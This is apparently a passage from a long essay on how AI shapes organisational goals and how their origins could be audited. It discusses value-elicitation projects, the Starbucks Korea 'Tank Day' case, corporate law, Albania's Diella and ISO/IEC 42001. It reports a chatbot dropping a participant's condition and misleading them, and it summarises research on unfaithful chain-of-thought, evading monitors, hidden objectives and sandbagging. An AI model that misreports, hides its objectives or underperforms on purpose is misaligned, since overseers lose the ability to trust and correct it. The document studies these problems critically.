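One participant answered the abortion question by writing that life is sacred to God and that the girl would be committing murder. When asked for a personal experience, the participant said they had thought they were pregnant at college and would have had an abortion then, but later changed their mind as their faith matured. They said they now tried to consider other people's feelings and looked to the Bible for guidance.

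The chatbot turned this into a card titled "Religious Adherence", which instructed ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant accepted it only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card was personal and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". That was misleading, since the project was meant to build a shared guide. The participant refused again, and the chatbot asked them to consider only their own conversations with ChatGPT. They agreed, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked them and submitted the card without that condition.

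In the graph, participants judged another value, "Faith-anchored personal growth", to be wiser. It directs ChatGPT toward the user's relationship with their faith and their conscience. So a conviction that abortion is murder contributed to a rule that leaves the decision to the user's conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues count this as a success, because the process found a personal value beneath an ideological statement. The rule may well be better for a chatbot that serves people of every religion. But this participant had twice rejected the broader version of the card, so it is hard to say they knowingly endorsed the result.

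The trace worked well here. The researchers published the whole conversation, so anyone can see that the condition went missing. If they had published only the card and a record of the participant's approval, the value would look properly endorsed.

When participants saw their own value beside its neighbours in the graph, 89 per cent thought it had ended up in a fair position. But people can consider a procedure fair without adopting the value that won, so this figure is better evidence that the process was legitimate than that participants endorsed the winning value.

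The 2024 paper reported no model trained on the graph, though its authors were preparing one. They showed GPT-4 looking up the card that suited each point in a conversation and using it to write a reply. An organisation could use goals this way without training a model, and each response would stay attached to the card used to write it.

### How OpenAI revised its Model Spec

OpenAI's participants helped to revise its Model Spec without seeing it. Each looked at between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained the ranking. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and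 criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing would score 50 if the task was to pick the better of two responses. As OpenAI points out, the ranking model had also learned from data about human preferences, so it might agree with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec. Running the same model without the Spec would show how much of the agreement is due to the Spec.

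OpenAI turned disagreements into proposed rules in two ways. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes and kept those that made the ranking model agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed a concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the automated method missed, but a researcher can't read every response from a much larger group.

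Staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, existing product plans and practical limits. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that they adopted some, including a clarification about political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI vendor, lists two they didn't adopt, one to allow political content tailored to particular audiences and one to allow erotica for adults. OpenAI had reasons for caution that participants may not have considered, since each person judged single conversations rather than the effect of millions of them.

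OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals, and it acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted them. A participant who ranked a blunt answer above a cautious one might have wanted bluntness in general, or might only have found the cautious answer badly written. Participants' written explanations help, but OpenAI's staff or models still inferred the rule, and the only people who knowingly endorsed it worked for the company.

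### Whether preferences and slogans are enough

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that rankings and free text both record too little about what people value. A ranking shows what someone chose but not why. A person who puts a career ahead of relationships gives the same ranking whether they are ambitious or under pressure from their family. Free text can contain reasons, but it can also contain slogans. "Family Values" might express a considered view about raising children or loyalty to a political party, and the words alone don't show which. Edelman and colleagues make the same criticism of corporate mission statements.

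"Full-Stack Alignment" argues that information about what people value is increasingly lost as it moves up through institutions. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, the platform records engagement, the company reports daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. The paper proposes "full-stack alignment", which means aligning AI systems and institutions with people's values at the same time. This would rely on "thick" models of value, which record how a value relates to a person's reasons, to other values and to social life.

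The diagnosis fits Facebook's history well, but the evidence for the remedy is much weaker. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", and their main worked example is the moral graph, which three of the lead authors had created. "Religious Adherence" shows that a structured card can lose a condition that the participant stated plainly in free text. Keeping both the card and the original words would be safer.

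Thick models would probably help most near the top of an organisation's goal hierarchy. The moral graph is designed to exclude criteria that are only means to an end, and most operational goals are such means. A hospital still needs a target for answering the phone, for example, and its managers can't work out from a card about compassion how many nurses to put on the line.

### Whose values an organisation could sample

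An obvious objection to using these methods for organisational goals is that a sample of the public has no authority over a particular hospital or charity. Huang and colleagues say their method doesn't cover organisational decisions, and they worry that people might treat it as suitable for such decisions. The natural response to the objection is that an organisation could sample its members, staff or customers instead.

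This works best for a cooperative, whose members own it and can vote on what a sample proposes. In other organisations, the choice of whom to ask can determine the result. Suppose a hospital scores proposals by multiplying the agreement of nurses and patients, and 95 per cent of nurses want at least two nurses on every ward at night. Only 60 per cent of patients agree, because they are asleep when the problem occurs. The score is 0.57, well below the threshold Huang and colleagues used, although the nurses know far more about the danger. Staff may also hide their real views if managers can identify them.

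Sampling can widen the range of goals people propose, and showing participants the final wording would help show whether they endorse it. The board would still have to decide whether to adopt the goal, and someone would need the power to change it later. In all three projects, the developers or researchers held that power.

Customers are a particularly risky group to sample if an organisation has already drifted from its original goals. The discount grocer whose prices rose until poor families shopped elsewhere would now be asking wealthier people what the shop is for, and they might sincerely endorse the premium range. To find out whether it still served its founders' purpose, the grocer would have to ask the families who had stopped coming.

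## Why it is hard to audit where a goal came from

Asking former customers what a shop is for is a simple way to check whether its goals have drifted. Chin and colleagues want organisations to make such checks routine. In the June 2026 version of their paper, they recommend explicit processes for auditing whether goals set with AI's help reflect an organisation's actual priorities, ideals and values, but they propose no method for the audit. They worry that organisations will otherwise adopt goals that are merely easy to optimise or to "reward hack", which means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose.

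### What an auditor would have to find out

A hypothetical city library service has a mission to reach people who seldom read. Its managers use a language model to write a plan and adopt the goal of moving half of all loans online within three years. To judge whether this goal reflects the service's priorities, an auditor first has to learn those priorities from a source other than the plan. The auditor then has to work out who or what suggested online lending, and whether the managers would have chosen it anyway.

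The auditor has to consider approval separately, because the councillors who voted for the library plan may not have understood that it could close branches. The auditor also has to compare the plan with the library's budget and staff time.

A trace like the one the hospital kept for its telephone line would help with all of this if the auditor had reason to believe it. A marketing scandal in South Korea shows how quickly an auditor can lose that reason.

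### The "Tank Day" promotion

On 18 May 2026, Starbucks Korea launched an online promotion for a large steel tumbler called the Tank. It named the event "Tank Day" and used the slogan "Tak on the desk!", in which *tak* imitates a thud. The date was the anniversary of the 1980 uprising in Gwangju, which the military dictatorship suppressed with tanks and troops. The slogan recalled the authorities' false claim in 1987 that Park Jong-chol, a student who had died under police torture, had collapsed when an investigator struck a desk with a "tak".

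Starbucks Korea withdrew its "Tank Day" promotion within hours, and its owner, Shinsegae Group, dismissed the chief executive, according to The Korea Herald's *Shinsegae chief apologizes over Starbucks Korea ‘Tank Day’ backlash*. Payments at the chain's cafés fell by 26 per cent in a week.

Inside Retail's *One week later, the Starbucks Korea boycott is still ongoing* gives the fullest published timeline, based on Shinsegae's internal investigation. The e-commerce team settled on the name and the date by 15 April. Team members told investigators they had picked a weekday because online sales were stronger then, and the Tank because it had the best stock and revenue projections of three featured products. The proposal went through four stages of approval, from the team leader to the chief executive. Seven people took part, and some signed without opening the attachment containing the design.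 To move faster, the company skipped the legal review it had used for earlier campaigns. On 8 May the team added the slogan without reporting it to management.

These were two separate failures. If the approvers signed before 8 May, opening the attachment would have shown them the name and the date but not the slogan. More careful approvers could have stopped "Tank Day", but they would have seen "Tak on the desk!" only if a rule had required fresh approval for later changes.

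### Whether AI wrote the slogan

The July 2026 version of Chin and colleagues' paper uses the case to show how an AI system can pursue a narrow task at the expense of an organisation's wider aims. Employees usually know, without being told, that they shouldn't embarrass their company. An AI system asked for a catchy phrase may not know this, and the one in this case allegedly produced a phrase that was catchy for the wrong reasons.

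AI's role in Starbucks Korea's "Tank Day" campaign is only alleged. Sing Tao Headline's *南韩星巴克「坦克日」风波︱员工认促销文案「问AI」 审核高层未睇图就批* (2026), which cites the Korean news agency Yonhap, reports that employees said they had asked a generative AI tool for a phrase to match an existing slogan about fitting the tumbler into a bag. But it was unclear whether the team had followed the AI's advice, according to MGR Online's *เทคทำพิษ! 'สตาร์บัคส์เกาหลี' เผยพนักงานใช้ 'เอไอ' ช่วยคิดแคมเปญ 'วันรถถัง' แต่ลืมว่าเป็นประเด็นอ่อนไหว*, a Thai report based on AFP.

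The employees may well have been telling the truth, but they were accused of deliberately mocking the dead, so they had a strong reason to prefer the explanation that a machine supplied the words. Shinsegae couldn't settle the question because three of the five team members refused to hand over their phones, and the company's messaging system had deleted the early planning messages after seven days. In August the police searched the headquarters for phones, messages and planning documents, still trying to establish whether the promotion was intentional (The Korea Herald, *Police raid Starbucks Korea over 'Tank Day' promotion controversy*). On 26 November the company said it was cooperating with the police investigation.

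In *Was the Starbucks Korea 'Tank Day' fiasco caused by AI?*, Breen (2026) suggests that companies are beginning to outsource judgement itself. They may be, but this case is weak evidence for it. People chose the name 'Tank Day' and the date, apparently for ordinary commercial reasons, and those choices would have caused outrage even with a harmless slogan.

### From a slogan to a goal

The Korean case can't show how AI affects strategic goals, because it involved a slogan. A slogan doesn't set a company's direction, and a bad one can become obvious in an afternoon. If moving library loans online were a mistake, that might take years to become clear, with no immediate public outcry. The case does show how an organisation can lose the evidence an auditor would need, since goals, like slogans, pass through drafts, attachments, signatures and late amendments.

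This problem is worse for goals because they may be audited years after they were set. Shinsegae began questioning people the day after the launch, and it was already too late to recover the messages from April. An auditor examining a three-year strategy would be looking for conversations from several years earlier, between people who might have left.

The three senses of "human-derived" also lead to different verdicts here. If the employees' account is right, the slogan didn't originate with a person, and management hadn't endorsed it, knowingly or otherwise. Yet the company could still change it, and did so within hours. An audit that gave one overall verdict on whether the slogan was human-derived would leave out the most useful finding, that the approval process failed but the company could still reverse the decision.

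### What a signature is worth

Nothing suggests that the approvers at Starbucks Korea knew about the AI tool, so their failure to open the attachments shows inattention to colleagues' work but isn't clear evidence of automation bias. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of decades of research, provides better evidence. It found automation bias among experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions did not reliably prevent it.

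*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, shows how much AI suggestions can sway people's judgement. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and about 45 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy among the least experienced fell from about 80 per cent to 20. The study tested individuals judging images that have correct answers, whereas a councillor reviewing a strategy has no such answer to compare it with, which probably makes a wrong suggestion harder to notice.

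In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that such policies can do harm, because having a human overseer makes a faulty system seem acceptable and shifts the blame to somebody with little power over it. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they depend on it.

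An organisation could gather such evidence about its own approvers by having an auditor slip a plainly unsuitable goal into a batch awaiting approval, then withdraw it before anyone acts on it. Airport security systems sometimes test screeners similarly, by inserting an image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag. If the library's councillors approved a target for closing the branch with the most first-time readers, their other signatures that evening would be weak evidence that they had considered what they were signing. Catching the planted goal would show only that they were paying attention, since they might still miss a subtler conflict with the mission.

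### Reasons written afterwards

A convincing justification shows that a goal is compatible with the mission, but not that anyone adopted it for the mission's sake, because a language model can justify the same goal under different missions in seconds. The library's plan justifies online lending on the grounds that it will reach people who never visit a branch. If the mission had been to keep branches lively, the plan could have said that moving routine loans online would free librarians to run events. If the mission had been to save public money, the plan could have pointed to the cost of buildings.

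People also invent reasons for their choices. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked participants which of two photographed faces was more attractive. The researchers sometimes used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked participants to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. A manager who sincerely explains why the library chose online lending could likewise be giving reasons formed after the decision.

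Researchers can test language models more directly because they can run the same question again with one thing changed. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that a certain answer was correct. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation was not necessarily honest.

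Those hints were artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in ordinary questions. They asked models whether X was greater than Y and, separately, whether Y was greater than X. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a sensible-looking argument each time. GPT-4o mini did this in about 13 per cent of question pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning did so in only 0.04 per cent. The rates may be different for newer models.

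Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a model can easily add false reasons to a simple answer, but has trouble hiding its intentions when it must write out the steps to solve a problem. This is encouraging for monitoring AI agents that do difficult work, but less helpful for auditing goals. A model can propose "move half of all loans online" without a long calculation, so it could easily attach false reasons to the proposal. The reasons in a finished board paper are even further from the reasoning that produced the goal, because somebody wrote or generated them to persuade an audience.

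### A standard that has changed too

Even when the stated reason for a goal is true, an auditor has to judge it against a standard such as the organisation's mission, which AI may also have shaped. Suppose the library's 2019 mission was to put books within reach of people who seldom read, and in 2025 managers used a language model to reword it to "inspire lifelong discovery across digital spaces". The goal of moving half of all loans online fits the new mission better than the old one. An auditor who compares the goal with the new mission will find that they agree closely, because the same kind of software shaped both.

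Nobody has measured how often organisations rewrite their values this way, but they often have the opportunity. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated from patterns of word use that language models had written or heavily edited up to 24 per cent of the text in corporate press releases by late 2024. The estimate doesn't cover mission statements, though the departments that work on press releases often work on those too.

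Interviews may not reveal the change either, because people who have adopted a model's values have no reason to regret them. The study of Claude conversations acknowledges this limitation. If an auditor asks a language model to compare the goal with the mission, its comparison may have the same bias.

Old versions of the mission and a record of who changed what would help. The auditor should then check whether the governing board decided to change the mission. If the board discussed the new emphasis and chose it, the library revised its purpose, but the change may be drift if the board thought it was approving better prose.

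### Records that part from practice

An organisation's paperwork can be in order and still reveal little about its work. "Institutionalized Organizations", a 1977 paper by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, argues that organisations adopt many formal structures because other people expect them, and that these structures often conflict with getting the job done. Organisations cope by decoupling, which means separating the official structure from daily activity and avoiding close inspection of the gap. Their goals become vague or easy to satisfy. Hospitals, for example, may be judged on treating patients instead of curing them.

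In "Decoupling Policy from Practice" (2001), James Westphal and Edward Zajac found that many large American companies announced programmes to buy back their own shares, which investors like, and then did not carry them out. This was more common where chief executives had more power over their boards. The finding is clear evidence that a whole organisation's stated policy can differ from its practice, but it concerns share buybacks, and no comparable study covers records of where goals came from.

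Starbucks Korea's legal review looks like small-scale decoupling, since staff skipped it when they were in a hurry. Seoul Shinmun's *스타벅스 22일 조기 영업종료…정용진·직원 역사교육 받는다* (2026) reports that the company later introduced a checklist for social sensitivity and closed all its cafés early one day in June so that staff could watch training videos. By November it had also tightened approvals in the e-commerce division and set up a content-review group within its audit team, according to Segye Ilbo's *‘스타벅스, 탱크데이’ 사태 반년…두 분기 연속 적자 속 신동우 대표의 반전카드는*. These steps could work, but much depends on whether a team can still launch a promotion before the reviewers have finished.

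A further danger, which the accounting scholar Michael Power described in *The Audit Society* (1997), is that organisations learn to produce whatever their auditors require. Auditors can't inspect everything an organisation does, so they increasingly inspect its internal control systems. Sometimes this leaves the organisation's real work unchanged, but people can also reshape that work to suit the auditor.

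Goal audits could fail in two ways. If every goal needs a documented link to the mission, the library's managers may write the links in the week before the audit. Or they may stop proposing goals whose value is hard to document, such as making lonely visitors feel welcome. In the second case they would really be following the rule, but the library would come to favour goals that are easy to audit, much as performance measures lead organisations to favour goals that are easy to count.

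### What a sample can miss

Auditors usually check a sample. Suppose the library has 40 goals and eight of them have no trace at all. An auditor picks ten goals at random and asks to see the trace for each. The probability that the sample contains none of the eight is

C(32, 10) / C(40, 10) ≈ 0.076

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The audit misses the problem entirely about 8 per cent of the time. Doubling the sample to 20 reduces this to about 0.2 per cent, so sampling is a perfectly good way to find missing records.

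Now suppose someone fills the eight gaps with invented traces. An auditor who only checks that a trace exists will pass all eight, however large the sample. To catch them, the auditor has to test whether each trace is true, for example by interviewing the people it names. Assume this exposes an invented trace one time in four, independently for each goal.

| What the auditor does | Eight goals have no trace | Eight goals have an invented trace |
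|---|---|---|
| Checks that a trace exists for 10 goals | Misses all eight 8% of the time | Misses all eight every time |
| Checks that a trace exists for 40 goals | Finds all eight | Misses all eight every time |
| Also interviews people about 10 goals | Misses all eight 8% of the time | Misses all eight 59% of the time |
| Also interviews people about 40 goals | Finds all eight | Misses all eight 10% of the time |

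An auditor who interviews people about every goal in the library when traces have been invented is slightly less likely to find a problem than one who glances at ten files when traces are simply missing. The assumption of independence also favours the auditor, whose chances would be worse if one manager wrote all eight traces and prepared everyone for the interviews.

An auditor with limited time should usually examine a few important goals closely rather than many superficially. It also helps to collect evidence that is hard to fabricate afterwards, such as dated drafts, earlier versions of a prompt, or an email from someone who opposed the goal. Starbucks Korea's seven-day limit on messages may have been sensible for privacy and storage, but it destroyed this kind of evidence. An organisation could keep messages about its dozen strategic goals for longer without keeping everything its staff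 write.

### Tests that don't depend on the record

Chin and colleagues suggest that individuals write down their goals before using AI extensively, and periodically review them without AI. Their suggestion covers only individuals, but it would suit organisations too. The library's board could spend a day writing down, without AI, what the service is for, what it would refuse to sacrifice, and how it would recognise failure. The board could then deposit a dated copy with someone outside the library, so that nobody could revise the statement unnoticed.

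The deposit would prove when the board finished the document, but not that members had kept AI out of it. For an organisation that already relies on AI, the deposit would also come late, and board minutes and speeches from before 2022 may be the best substitute, even if they cover different questions from the ones an auditor now has.

A more demanding test is to have separate groups set goals without AI and compare the results. Each side needs more than one group, because any two committees will disagree. Suppose the library sets up two groups with AI and two without, and each proposes ten goals. If any two of the four groups share about four goals, the tool has had no visible effect. If the two groups with AI share eight goals with each other but only two with either group that worked without it, the tool is probably steering them.

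In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser used a similar design with short stories, giving some writers ideas from a language model and others none. The stories written with AI ideas were more similar to each other, which nobody could have seen from one story alone. The participants were individuals writing fiction, so the experiment supports the method of comparison more than any prediction about strategy. Using four groups would also be too expensive for most organisations, except for their biggest decisions. And a difference between the groups wouldn't show which goals were better.

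The cheapest test is to change a stated value and see whether the recommendation changes. This resembles the hint experiments, in which researchers altered one part of the question instead of trusting the model's explanation. The library's auditor would run the original request many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The auditor would also need a version with new wording but the same meaning, to see how much wording matters by itself. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

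| Mission given to the model | Runs that recommend moving loans online |
|---|---|
| Reach people who seldom read | 18 of 20 |
| The same mission, reworded | 17 of 20 |
| Keep neighbourhood branches busy | 16 of 20 |

The model recommends online lending almost as often to a service whose mission is to keep branches busy as to one whose mission is to attract new readers, so the plan's claim that the goal came from the mission is doubtful. The claim would be much more believable if the model had recommended online lending to the first service only three times out of 20.

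Failing this test doesn't always indicate a problem, since one goal can serve two different missions, so the auditor should choose an altered value that clearly conflicts with the goal. A model might also pass without weighing anything, by picking up the word "branches" and recommending something about branches. The test covers only the model's share of the decision, and it works only while the library can still use the same model and has kept its original prompt. The nearest equivalent for the managers is to ask them, before they see any results, what would make them give up the goal. A manager who can't think of anything probably didn't adopt it for the reason in the plan.

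### Audits of models with a planted objective

None of these tests has a known success rate for organisations, because nobody knows the true origin of the goals. AI researchers have avoided this problem by planting an objective in a model and asking other people to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model on invented documents claiming that reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, had 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit some of these preferences to get high scores. The model also exploited preferences it had never been rewarded for satisfying, and when asked, it generally wouldn't admit that it was pursuing high scores.

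Four teams who didn't know the model's objective had up to three days to investigate. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. Four teams are too few to reliably estimate how often audits succeed, and the teams differed in more than their access, but the result suggests that access matters. An auditor who can interview managers but not read their drafts and messages is in roughly the fourth team's position.

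In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues later gave the same problem to an AI agent, which identified the planted objective in 13 per cent of its attempts. Pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42 per cent. Pooling might also help in auditing an organisation's goals, if several auditors worked separately before comparing findings.

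Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery and secret political loyalties. Tools that worked well by themselves often failed to help an AI investigator that had to decide when to use them and how to interpret the results. Models that learned their hidden behaviour from example conversations were harder to audit than models that learned it from documents describing it. If this has a parallel in organisations, priorities that staff absorb from many AI-written examples would be harder to detect than priorities a consultant set out in a memo.

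All these experiments studied single models, which an auditor can copy, question thousands of times and reset. An auditor can't do this with an organisation, where staff remember earlier interviews and lawyers may limit what the auditor learns. The experiments also used deliberately planted objectives, but goals can drift without anyone intending it, and then there may be no single hidden objective to find.

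Audits can be unreliable even in a laboratory when the team being audited prepares for them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues had one team train five models, some of which deliberately underperformed. A second team could question the models, study their internals and retrain them, but could not reliably tell which ones were underperforming on purpose.

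## Laws, standards and proposals that keep goal-setting with people

Auditors often can't establish where a goal came from, so an organisation may do better to limit what AI can decide. Chin and colleagues propose such a limit in the July 2026 version of their paper. Under their proposal, an AI system may set operational goals, as long as people check them before acting on them. For strategic goals, it should supply only analysis, without suggesting goals, and the management board or whichever body normally decides should choose them.

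### Why the limit depends on the level of the goal

One reason for the limit is that strategic goals are much harder to prove wrong than operational ones. A decision to enter a foreign market may look sensible for years, and if it fails, managers may never know whether the strategy or the economy was to blame.

Chin and colleagues also argue that AI systems have few strategic decisions to learn from, because organisations rarely make them. A firm that reviews its strategy every four years makes ten such decisions in 40 years, while a warehouse that sets a packing target every working day makes about 250 decisions a year. They suggest using process mining, which reconstructs how an organisation works from its computer logs, to train or verify AI systems for particular operational tasks.

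The argument about scarce examples needs adjusting for language models, which are trained on many accounts of business strategy. Those accounts lack evidence of how the same company would have done with a different strategy. More such accounts wouldn't necessarily help, and the models that recommended differentiation to nearly every company had already been trained on plenty of them.

The ban on models suggesting strategic goals is stricter than it needs to be for people to knowingly endorse their goals. It mainly protects the range of options, and a board could get much of that benefit by writing its own list of goals before asking a model for more. Analysis can also steer a decision without suggesting a goal. For example, ranking three foreign markets by expected revenue favours revenue over other measures of success.

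### When operational goals add up to a strategy

The management scholars Henry Mintzberg and James Waters argued in "Of Strategies, Deliberate and Emergent" (1985) that a strategy can emerge from a series of smaller decisions without anyone planning it. This is a problem for a rule that lets AI systems set only lower-level goals, because their smaller decisions could together form a strategy that no person chose.

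Suppose the city library's branches use 1,000 hours of staff time a week. Each month an AI scheduling system proposes moving 3 per cent of the remaining hours to the online service, which has a backlog of requests. The manager checks each proposal, sees that the backlog is falling, and approves it. After two years the branches have

1,000 × 0.97²⁴ ≈ 481 hours

The manager has followed Chin and colleagues' proposal exactly, and every monthly goal passed its check. But the library has moved more than half its staff time away from the branches, a change the councillors would surely have wanted to debate.

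A better rule would add up all the changes since the board's last decision. If the councillors had to review any total reduction of more than 10 per cent, they would have seen this one in the fourth month, when branch hours had fallen to about 885. They would still have to choose in advance which totals to watch, and the system could leave the hours unchanged and move the most experienced librarians instead.

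Handing over operational goals may also weaken people's ability to set strategic ones. Chin and colleagues cite experiments from 2026 in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant. After the researchers took the assistant away, they solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent among people who had never had it. Setting corporate strategy is very different from solving fractions, but managers often learn how a business works by setting small targets and watching some fail.

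### What company directors may delegate

Company law already limits who can run a business. Section 172 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires a director to act in the way the director "considers, in good faith," most likely to promote the company's success for its members as a whole, while having regard to matters such as long-term consequences, employees and the company's reputation. Section 173 requires directors to exercise independent judgement, although they may follow the company's constitution, or an agreement the company has properly made, even if this restricts their later choices. Section 174 requires them to use reasonable care, skill and diligence.

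The Act leaves most of the detail on delegation to each company's articles. The standard articles apply to a private company limited by shares unless it chooses others. They let directors delegate their powers to "such person or committee" as they think fit, and revoke the delegation. An AI system is not a legal person, so directors can't delegate powers to it in this sense. They can use it as a tool, or delegate to a manager who uses it.

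They must still supervise that manager. *Re Barings (No 5)* (1999) concerned directors of the bank that Nick Leeson's unauthorised trading had destroyed. The High Court held that directors may rely on others but must understand the business well enough to oversee them. This duty at least helps with the library's problem, because a director who delegates small decisions remains responsible for noticing their combined effect.

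In Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are incorporated, section 141 of the General Corporation Law places a corporation's business under the management or direction of a board. Every director must be a natural person. The board can leave daily management to officers and give many of its powers to committees of directors, but a committee can't amend the bylaws or approve a merger that needs a stockholder vote.

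Section 141 also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees, or outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. The provision describes these experts as persons, so a director who relied directly on a language model would have a weaker claim to protection than one who relied on an employee's report, even if the same model had written most of that report.

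The Delaware Supreme Court applied the duty of care strictly in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). It found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement, much as managers at Starbucks Korea signed without opening an attachment. A year later, Delaware allowed corporations to exempt directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness. The duty remains, but a director who neglects it may face little financial risk.

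None of these provisions mentions AI or prohibits a board from adopting a strategy that a language model wrote. They address whether directors informed themselves, used their own judgement and can take back what they have delegated. They therefore protect endorsement and changeability, but do not restrict where a goal originates. Courts are also reluctant to second-guess business decisions, so they may find it hard to distinguish a board that understood a strategy from one that did not but kept good minutes.

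### What a stated purpose adds

A company can also write a purpose into its constitution. If a UK company has purposes other than benefiting its members, section 172 of the Act requires its directors to work to achieve them. Delaware offers a form called the public benefit corporation, which Anthropic and OpenAI both use. The certificate of incorporation of such a company must name at least one specific public benefit. The directors must balance that benefit against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of other people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

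At least every two years, the corporation must send its stockholders a statement of the board's objectives for promoting the benefit, its standards for measuring progress, and an assessment of how well the company has done. Stockholders can then follow a short path from the purpose to the objectives and measures. The purpose is also a fairly stable baseline because changing it normally takes a stockholder vote. A manager can't simply ask a language model to reword it, as the library's managers did with their mission.

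The protection is limited because the named benefit can be very broad and boards have wide freedom to balance it against profit. Generally, the only people who can sue over that balance are stockholders with at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Customers and the public have no right to sue over it. A board could also have a language model write both the objectives and the assessment, and the statement would still look complete.

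### Albania's virtual minister

Albania appeared to go much further than any company in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI-generated minister called Diella. She would oversee all public procurement, the government's purchases from outside suppliers, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025). Rama promised that tenders would be completely free of corruption.

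The legal documents were more modest. The president's decree on the 16-member cabinet didn't include Diella, the German broadcaster DW reported, and Rama himself received "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". According to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026), he also said that the government was delegating only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions.

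The Constitutional Court confirmed in October 2026 that no power had passed to the software. It rejected a challenge by 39 opposition lawmakers, largely because the decrees addressed one person and laid down no general rules. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) summarises the full reasons, which the court published on 9 November. The court described Diella as a platform without legal personality or the ability to act independently. It said that AI can't create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, and that officials who hold a power remain responsible for how they use it through AI. The court also called for human oversight and a way to suspend a system if someone might have manipulated its data.

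*Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges would have struck the provisions down. A third agreed with the result but thought the majority had gone beyond what the lawmakers asked. The court's general remarks on AI weren't needed to decide the case, so it is unclear how firmly they will bind later governments.

After a year, Diella's role in tenders was still unclear and its technical specifications had barely been drawn up, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Prosecutors had meanwhile put the head of the agency that built Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest while investigating rigged tenders. The investigative network OCCRP found that nobody had yet been convicted and that the suspect contracts did not include Diella's own development, according to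 24 Orë's *Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* (2026). Rama has since announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, and promised that people will be able to check the process by hand (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*).

Diella therefore offers little evidence about what happens when AI sets public goals. If such a system does start work, much will depend on who chooses the criteria for a tender. The weight given to each criterion could decide, for example, whether a bid that scores 90 for price and 60 for quality beats one that scores 75 for price and 85 for quality.

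| Weight on price and quality | First bid | Second bid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 81 | 78 | First |
| 50% and 50% | 75 | 80 | Second |

Software that proposed the weights would be setting an operational goal for the government, even if an official signed the contract. The court's principle makes that official answerable for the result but doesn't ensure that they knew why price counted for 70 per cent.

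### AI objectives under ISO/IEC 42001

Organisations that use AI can also follow ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard from December 2023 for managing AI systems. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation complies.

Clause 6.2 of the standard requires an organisation to set AI objectives for the relevant functions and levels. These must be consistent with its AI policy and, where practicable, measurable. The organisation must document and communicate them, monitor progress and update them when appropriate. It must also plan what it will do, what resources it will need, who will be responsible, when the work will be finished and how it will evaluate the results. An annex lists possible objectives, such as fairness, privacy and safety.

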